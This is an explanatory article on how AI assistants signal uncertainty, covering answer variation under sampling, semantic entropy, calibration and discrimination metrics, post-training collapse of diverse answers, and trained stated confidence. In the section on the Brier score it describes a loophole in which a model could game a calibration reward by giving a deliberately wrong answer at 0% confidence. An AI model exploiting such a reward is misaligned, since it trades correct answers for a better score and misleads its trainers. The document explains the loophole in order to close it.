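# Varying answers and stated confidence as ways an AI assistant communicates uncertainty

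## Repeated answers, stated confidence and what it means to be calibrated

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions with a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. The model is often uncertain about a fact, and the assistant's answers can show this in two ways. They may differ when the user repeats the question, such as 1871 the first time and 1873 the second. Or the assistant may give one answer and indicate its confidence, either with a number ("about 60% sure") or with a hedge, a phrase such as "I think" that weakens the claim.

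Comparing repeated answers with stated confidence matters because of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), standard post-training methods tend to push a model towards its most likely answer. If an assistant gives the same answer more often when asked the same question again, variation is lost as a signal of doubt, and users have to learn about the model's uncertainty from the wording of the answer.

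### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If the model gives one continuation a probability of 60% and another 30%, the first will appear about twice as often over many runs.

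A setting called temperature controls how closely the draw follows the model's probabilities. The model first computes a raw score *z* for each token, and the usual formula, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the first candidate's probability approaches 100%.

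Developers also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-*k* sampling, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes, chooses only from the *k* most probable tokens, so with *k* = 2 the 10% candidate above would never appear.

How often an answer comes back depends on the settings as well as on the model. Someone who sees the same answer in eight runs out of ten cannot tell whether the model gives it a probability of 80% and was sampled at a temperature of 1, or gives it 60% and was sampled at 0.5. Researchers who want to read repeated answers as probabilities therefore tend to sample at a temperature of 1, but outsiders cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a program that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can get an error, and Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

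Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model from the Qwen family 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. The texts varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. After the company rewrote the relevant routines so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts were identical.

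This sort of variation reflects server traffic at least as much as the model's uncertainty, although it can appear only where two continuations were already almost equally likely.

### Wording and meaning

The Feynman texts were identical for their first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this difference isn't evidence that the model was unsure where Feynman was born.

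DeepSeek-V3's answers varied in a quite different way in May 2025. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all without a hedge. The true date is in autumn. A reader who saw all three dates would know from the answers alone that at least two were wrong, but any one of them would look like an ordinary date by itself.

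Here, "variation across samples" means only disagreement in meaning among repeated answers to one question. Measuring it takes an extra step because the same idea can be worded in many ways, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. They use a second language model to reduce each output to a short standard answer, then count how often each answer appears. The result is the answer distribution, which is the share of each distinct answer when a model gets the same question many times.

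Deciding which answers are equivalent takes judgement, and researchers do it differently. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also used a language model for this. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, matched strings of characters, which takes less computation. The choice of method hardly matters for a birth year, but string matching would treat "J. S. Bach" and "Johann Sebastian Bach" as different answers.

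The number of samples matters too. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measure confidence by the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, and note that this measure is coarse when samples are few. Two samples can only give 50% or 100%. With ten samples, the number used in *Just Ask for Calibration*, an answer with a true share of 60% will often appear anywhere from 45% to 75% of the time by chance. A hundred samples narrow that range to roughly 55% to 65%.

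### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the degree of certainty a model expresses in its answer, in numbers or in words. Researchers mostly get a number by asking the model for one. Wei and colleagues told each model to give its best guess, along with the percentage chance that it was correct.

A model generates a stated confidence, such as 60%, token by token, just as it generates the answer, with both the question and the answer as input. This process doesn't force the stated figure to match the share of repeated answers that agree, so the model in effect has two confidences, which an investigator can compare with the truth and with each other. Agreement between the stated confidence and the repeated answers is called faithfulness, and it is separate from whether either one is accurate.

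### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of all the claims that a model holds at 70%, 70% should be true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts it formally. Let *C* be the confidence and let *Z* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(Z=1 \mid C) = C.$$

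The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on a hundred answers and gets 70 right, and states 60% on another hundred and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

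The definition of calibration applies to both stated confidence and repeated answers. Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. For repeated answers, Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence. In both cases, calibration is a property of a large set of answers. A single claim, made with 60% confidence, that a composer was born in 1871 is either true or false, but it isn't enough to judge calibration.

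A model can be calibrated and still not help users decide which answers to trust. If it states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

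Three invented models show that a model can have one of the two properties without the other. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
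|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on fifty answers (40 right), 40% on the other fifty (20 right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 99% on all 60 right answers, 95% on all 40 wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The third model sounds very overconfident, but anyone who knew its habits could perfectly sort its right answers from its wrong ones. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their comparison because it measures only how well answers are ranked, whereas stated figures are often on the wrong scale and the share of agreeing samples is coarse.

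The second model is closer to real ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong a quarter of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Good calibration does not prevent that loss, but it does mean that if the model answers anyway and gives its confidence, the figures will be right on average.

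### One composer, four assistants

The rest of this discussion uses one invented example. A user asks for the birth year of a minor composer, and the model's underlying belief is 60% for 1871, 30% for 1873 and 10% for 1878. "Belief" here means the probabilities that the model gives to the three answers, after grouping responses with the same meaning, and implies nothing about an inner life.

These beliefs are calibrated in a fairly demanding sense, because even the less probable answers in the composer example must be correct at the rate the model assigns them. Across many such questions, answers that the model puts at 30% are correct 30% of the time, and answers it puts at 10% are correct 10% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly study a weaker property, which considers only the most probable answer to each question. Real models may not be this well calibrated, but we assume it so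 that the assistants below differ only in what they tell the user.

Four assistants could be built on this model. An assistant can be fixed, always giving the most probable year, or varying, drawing each year with the probability the model assigns it. Either kind can be hedged, stating the probability of the year it gives, or flat, giving only the year.

| Assistant | Year it gives | A message that one user might receive |
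|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hedged | Always 1871 | "The birth year is 1871, but I'm only about 60% sure." |
| Varying and flat | 1871 in 60% of conversations, 1873 in 30%, 1878 in 10% | "The birth year is 1873." |
| Fixed and flat | Always 1871 | "The birth year is 1871." |
| Varying and hedged | 1871 in 60% of conversations, 1873 in 30%, 1878 in 10% | "The birth year is 1873, but I'm only about 30% sure." |

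The table shows only one of the three possible messages for each varying assistant. The varying and flat assistant is an invented counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays, though nobody knows whether DeepSeek-V3 produced those dates at calibrated rates. In six conversations out of ten, the varying and flat assistant sends exactly the same message as the fixed and flat one. The two hedged assistants also match in six conversations out of ten, when both answer 1871 with a stated confidence of 60%. The varying and hedged assistant's other messages can read oddly. For example, one user in ten gets the answer 1878 with a stated confidence of only 10%.

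## How uncertainty becomes variation, and how post-training removes it

The composer example started from known beliefs of 60% for 1871, 30% for 1873 and 10% for 1878. An investigator testing a real model sees only its answers, and has to estimate their distribution and turn it into a single number.

### From samples to a confidence figure

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers by meaning, putting two together if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A small language model trained to detect entailment makes this decision. It is given the question along with each answer, because the word "Paris" alone entails nothing. On 300 answers labelled by hand, the model's decisions matched the researchers' labels about 93% of the time for one set of questions and 96% for another.

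Mistakes in grouping the answers directly affect the result. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a British television service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and to "1998" in others. The test put these in different groups, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers differed only in precision. The same could easily happen with a composer's birthday.

The simplest figure to take from the groups is the share of the largest one, which is 60% for the composer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and his co-authors introduced, uses all the groups:

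$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* runs over the groups, and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*. Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread out. For the composer it is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90,$$

compared with a maximum of about 1.10 for three groups. Without the grouping step the figure would be too high. If the model writes "1871" in 35% of its answers and "He was born in 1871" in another 25%, counting these as different answers raises the entropy to 1.31, although the model is no less sure of the year.

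The original method adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled texts. Many commercial assistants don't provide these probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that just counts the answers in each group. It worked about as well.

Two distributions can have the same largest share but different entropies. In the composer example, the largest share is 60%. If the other 40% were all on 1873, the entropy would be 0.67, and if it were spread evenly over four other years, the entropy would be 1.23. Entropy therefore captures more of the distribution. An investigator can use either measure to rank questions by doubt, but can check only the largest share directly for calibration, because entropy isn't a probability.

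Semantic entropy predicted errors fairly well in the models of its time. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and all had already been post-trained for chat or for following instructions, so post-training evidently doesn't always destroy the signal.

### Why a pretrained model's variation tracks its accuracy

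Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining leads a model to give an answer about as often as that answer is likely to be right, even though it rewards the model only for predicting the next token. An answer the model gives 60% of the time would then be right 60% of the time. Their reason is that a model without this property could easily reduce its training loss further.

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on many questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% on these questions and scaling up the alternatives to fill the gap would reduce the average loss by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.02 per question, without the model learning any new facts. Pretraining is a very long search for reductions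 like this, so one would expect it to find such a simple one.

A language model can't directly adjust its confidence in 1871, because it writes one token at a time, and "1871", "He was born in 1871" and "The composer's birth year is 1871" all begin differently. To make every version less likely, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. It therefore needs some internal estimate, before it writes anything, of how likely its answer is to end up as 1871.

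Nakkiran and colleagues prove two parts of this argument. First, a model's grouped answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of the kind just described can reduce its loss. They also prove a version of this for models that are only close to calibrated. Second, if a model can compute, at each point in its answer, the probability that the answer will end up in its most likely group, then a small additional circuit is enough to apply the rule token by token.

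The rest of the argument is conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy to learn, but the proof about small circuits shows only that a model could represent the correction, not that training would find it. It also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training text. That is plausible for trivia but much less so for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where the researchers say they would expect models to behave differently.

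Even if the conjecture is right, it covers only the most probable answer. The researchers doubt that the fuller calibration assumed in the composer example holds in general, because it would require a model to learn too large a family of corrections.

The experiments support the conjecture quite strongly. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. When pretrained models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the large ones, so calibration here doesn't seem to require high accuracy. Small models are wrong more often, but their answers also vary correspondingly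 more.

The theory does not guarantee calibration after post-training, and many post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison measured Mistral-7B at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, uses the same loss as pretraining and left calibration mostly intact. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers where a rater preferred one to the other, uses a different loss and left the model badly miscalibrated.

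Calibration also failed when models without post-training reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that has yet to work through a problem usually cannot predict its final answer, so it lacks the early estimate that the correction needs. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict each model's final answers from the question alone, and the models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. Many current assistants fall outside the theory both because they have been post-trained and because they reason at length before they answer.

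### How rewards sharpen the distribution

The composer example shows why rewarding correct answers would reduce variation. A model that picks years in proportion to its confidence in each is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. One that always answers 1871 is right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness therefore favours the second model. Users get more correct answers, but on the 40% of such questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, it now gives the same wrong answer every time, where previously its answers would have varied.

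Human preferences can push in the same direction for a different reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters like typical text, meaning text to which a pretrained model gives a high probability. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness and found that raters still judged the more typical answer more helpful on average. If typicality adds to the reward with weight α, the optimum of the usual training objective is

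$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

In this formula, π<sub>ref</sub> is the pretrained model, *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's actual usefulness, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to π<sub>ref</sub>. When several answers are equally useful, the exponential term cancels and only the power γ remains. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it is built into the model, so a user cannot undo it by choosing a temperature of 1.

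When α equals β, the probabilities of the composer's years change as they did at a temperature of 0.5 in the earlier example. When α is four times β, the 60%, 30% and 10% become about 97%, 3% and almost nothing. The years aren't equally useful, since only one can be right, but raters who don't look up the composer can't tell which one that is, so they favor the most typical answer.

The paper's clearest example is a question with many good answers. When asked to name a US state, a post-trained model said California 95% of the time and Texas in most of the rest. Losing variation here doesn't reduce accuracy, and the original variation never indicated doubt. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a list of states with probabilities, the model produced a distribution close to the one in a large pretraining corpus, so post-training had apparently not erased that information.

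### How often all the answers agree

Sharpening becomes answer collapse when repeated answers stop varying at all, even where the model may be wrong. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tried to measure how common this is. Liu asked a post-trained model, Qwen3-14B, 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each at a temperature of 1, and counted how many questions had all ten answers fall into a single group.

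The result depends heavily on the grouping method. Merging answers that share enough pairs of adjacent characters left 40% of the questions with a single group. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning, gave 79%. On a subset of 200 questions, two-way entailment left only 6% to 9% with a single group, compared with 28.5% for the character method. Liu thinks the entailment test is too strict and separates answers that agree on the main point but add different details. That may well be right, but the estimates still vary widely for what is supposed to be one phenomenon.

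Liu's comparisons between models all use the character method on the same 200 questions:

| Model | Training | Questions with a single answer group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | Pretraining only | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | Full post-training | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | Full post-training | 5.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | Instruction tuning | 1.0% |
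| Tulu-3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.5% |

The two Qwen rows are the best evidence that post-training causes the loss, because the models share an architecture and Liu ran them at the same numerical precision. Liu could also test Zephyr's intermediate stages, and the rate rose from zero for the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO, which fits the pattern that Nakkiran's group found in calibration. Tulu-3 also went through DPO but hardly changed, so the training recipe seems to matter a great deal. Liu lists variants of preference training designed to keep more diversity but did not test them.

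The exact percentages call for caution. The base version of Qwen averaged more than nine groups for every ten answers. These groups seem unlikely to represent nine different opinions on a typical question, so some of the contrast with the post-trained version is probably a difference in wording. The percentages also depend on the length of the answers. On 50 questions, the post-trained Qwen's answers formed a single group 32% of the time when Liu cut them off at 40 tokens, and 8% when they could run to 200. Longer answers can differ in more characters without differing in meaning.

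The embedding results also have problems. For 50 questions asked of the instruct version of Mistral-7B, two embedding models put all the answers in a single group on 78% and 92% of the questions, although the character method had found almost no single-group questions for that model. The two also barely agreed about which questions had more groups, with a correlation of 0.03. Liu interprets this as two independent methods reaching the same conclusion, but at least one of them may have been measuring something other than agreement in meaning. The reported share of single-group questions also rises from 28% to 55% as the overlap required to merge two answers increases, even though a stricter requirement should produce more groups.

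Liu reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on questions where all ten answers agree. This follows from the definition, because every such question has an entropy of zero and AUROC counts ties as half. The figure would be the same for a model that was right on every question but one. It matters more how many questions have full agreement and how often the model is wrong on them. A model that knows the answer should repeat it, so the 40% includes an unknown number of questions where agreement is appropriate.

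Token entropy, the model's average uncertainty over the next token within one answer, was still a weak signal of whether an answer was correct on those same questions, with an AUROC of 0.60. In half of TruthfulQA's categories, the model was more certain when it was wrong. In the Zephyr series, token entropy fell by about a third between the base model and the end of DPO, so some uncertainty remained in the individual choices of words.

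The work has a single author and covers only models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It is good evidence that post-training can remove much of the variation in a model's answers, and that raising the temperature to 1.5 doesn't restore all of it. It is much weaker evidence of how much variation today's assistants have lost.

### Larger models

Research on larger models in 2026 also finds little variation, but none of it compares a large model with its own pretrained version. These models also know more, which is a legitimate reason for their answers to vary less. The results therefore show how little variation remains, but not how much of the loss post-training caused.

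Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, and that answer was right on 48% of questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave its most common answer 82% of the time, and that answer was right on 52% of questions. When at least 80% of the full model's samples gave the same answer, that answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

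GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but Ding saw a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models that used 48 questions and ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those shared answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the effect. With four options, even random guessing produces some agreement, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. On competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's most common answer to a problem made up only 46% of its answers on average. Its answers still varied a lot when problems were too hard for it and it had no short list to choose from.

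*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions in one official law school admission test, while small models did so on 35% to 45% of the questions in a larger set. The frontier models were nearly always right, so most of this agreement was warranted. But when they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option all five times. Across 1,037 questions, using the majority of five answers instead of the first answer corrected only 18 of GPT-5's mistakes.

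*EarthRecord* (2026) covers the most recent models and tests whether AI agents can work out changes in land use from satellite images. Each model attempted 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and mixed on 13. So it failed every time on most of the questions where it made any mistake. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the opposite pattern, with mixed results on 83 questions and complete failure on 50. These counts don't show whether a model's three wrong answers to a question were the same. If they differed, a user comparing them would have had some warning.

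### Errors that repeat

Even without collapse, a model may repeat a false answer because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help in such cases. They limit it to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted self-consistent errors, which it defined as wrong answers where 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. It tested Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

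The sampling temperature was 0.5, which makes answers more consistent than sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities would. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a wrong answer and 10% to a single alternative. Fifteen samples will all agree about 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 21% of the time at a temperature of 1. Some of the errors in this count would have shown a little variation at the more usual temperature of 1.

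Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 in separating these errors from right answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. Much of that drop arises because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. The drop in other methods is more telling, because it included classifiers trained on the models' internal states, which don't use repeated answers. The internal states behind self-consistent errors seem to resemble those behind right answers more closely than the states behind other errors do.

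Asking a different model could help, since it may not have learned the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Ding found more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in half to 71% of cases, depending on the Claude model. The findings are compatible because Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, with just three wrong options to choose from, whereas Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted every one on which the first model had repeated an error. A second model will therefore often catch a repeated mistake, but two models that agree may both be wrong.

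### Variation that does not come from doubt

Variation can also make a model look less sure than it should be, as happened when step-by-step reasoning broke calibration in the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues. When pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on grade-school mathematics, they often reached different final answers. The most common answer had only a modest share of the samples, yet it was almost always right, because slips in the reasoning led to many different wrong numbers while correct working always led to the same answer. Treating that answer's share as its probability of being correct would have greatly understated its reliability.

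Sampling settings other than temperature also affect how much answers vary. When Liu restricted sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, Qwen's share of single-group questions rose from 28.5% to 33.5%.

The wording of the question is harder to deal with, because users rarely ask the same thing twice in the same words. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, rephrased prompts without changing their meaning and found that common methods for estimating a model's confidence often gave different figures for the same answer, even when those methods did well on calibration or discrimination. The study left out methods that rely on repeated sampling, so its results don't show how much the answers themselves would change.

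On 48 of the science questions, Ding kept the text the same but shuffled the four options, then drew 50 new answers for each order. GPT-4.1 settled on the same option under all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. Someone who repeated a question in its original layout could thus see near-unanimous answers and conclude that the model was sure, even though a different order would have produced another answer, perhaps just as consistently.

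## How stated confidence is produced, and how well it matches the truth

Even when a model gives the same answer every time, it can also give a number for its confidence. Developers can get this number by asking for it in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on examples of suitable confidence, or rewarding it for numbers that fit the outcomes. How well the number predicts whether the answer is right depends heavily on the method.

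### Asking for a figure

The simplest method is to ask for a number in the prompt, and more elaborate requests add little. Del and colleagues tested six methods on three open reasoning models. Three methods asked for a number with the answer, and the other three used a second pass to judge the reasoning. In mathematics, the plain request had an AUROC of 0.73 and the best alternative 0.74. In the humanities, five of the six methods fell between 0.70 and 0.72.

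The form of the reply matters much more, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, had five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters express confidence in three ways: giving a number, picking one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and choosing whether to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25, whereas formats that measured the same underlying confidence would rank the questions in much the same order.

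Under that scoring, answering raises the expected score only if the chance *p* of being right is above two thirds, because the expected gain is *p* − 2(1 − *p*). The models stated confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies but passed on 27% of those questions, so a stated 90% from a model of this size evidently means very little.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found a closer link between stated confidence and decisions in larger models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, then decided separately whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that did not reason first, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, while rescaled token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence usually predicted the later decision better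 than it predicted correctness, and four reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. If so, it will probably fail on popular misconceptions, as repeated answers do.

### Training on confidence labels

Fine-tuning can tie a model's stated confidence to its actual results. In an early case described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in a given answer to a question, using measured accuracy as the target. Choosing a target is difficult because one right or wrong answer doesn't show how likely the model was to be right.

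*ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence without choosing a target figure for each answer. The model spreads probability over the possible confidence figures, and training penalises the squared gap between those figures and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The paper proves that the average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to the true chance of being right. A model can therefore learn to state 60% even if no training example is labelled 60%.

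The training target for stated confidence can also come from the model's internal states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads these states, to estimate confidence, then fine-tunes a reasoning model to state that estimate.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that edits the answer after the model has written it. The system estimates a confidence, corrects it using past outcomes, looks up hedges that convey roughly that probability, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the system, although language models judged how confident each wording sounded. The initial estimate can come from repeated answers, so a developer could use the system to turn variation between answers into a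 hedge.

### Why the Brier score favours the true belief

*ConfTuner* and several recent reward schemes build on the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Suppose the assistant answers 1871, which has a 60% chance of being right, and states a confidence of *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

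$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = 0.24 + (q-0.6)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when *q* is 0.6. The other 0.24 comes from the uncertainty itself and is the same whatever confidence the assistant states. Stating 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.33, and stating 100% raises it to 0.40.

Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of the squared one, its expected value would be 0.6 − 0.2*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 100%. A model trained on it would learn to state 100% confidence in anything it judged more likely than not. Expected calibration error isn't a proper scoring rule either, as Xia and colleagues point out, because a model can bring it to zero by stating its average accuracy every time.

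Used alone as a reward, the Brier score has a loophole. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no penalty at all, which beats 0.24. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), and with *Z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

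$$R = Z - (q-Z)^2.$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore does best by choosing the most probable answer and stating its true probability. For the composer, answering 1871 with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, 1873 with 30% earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% earns nothing. A model that reached this optimum through training would be the fixed and hedged assistant.

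Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score penalises a right answer by −ln *q* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *q*). 1871 at 60% would then score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberate error would score higher. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, which is small enough that the point for a correct answer outweighs it.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same reward as RLCR by averaging over users who tolerate different risks of error. For example, suppose each user acts on an answer only if its stated confidence exceeds their own threshold *t*. A user who acts gains 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses *t* if it is wrong. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average payoff is exactly half the RLCR reward, so the stated confidence that maximizes the reward also maximizes the average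 payoff across users.

RLCR worked very well on the kind of question it was trained on and less well elsewhere. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. After training that rewarded only correctness, the model had an expected calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. After RLCR, it had 0.03 and 0.69, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62%. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR, which is still large for anyone who takes the model's stated confidence literally.

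The reward mattered much more than the prompt. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence figure reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

### Coarse figures

Models that have had no such training tend to choose from a handful of round numbers. In the Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values across the whole dataset, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures also clustered on a few values.

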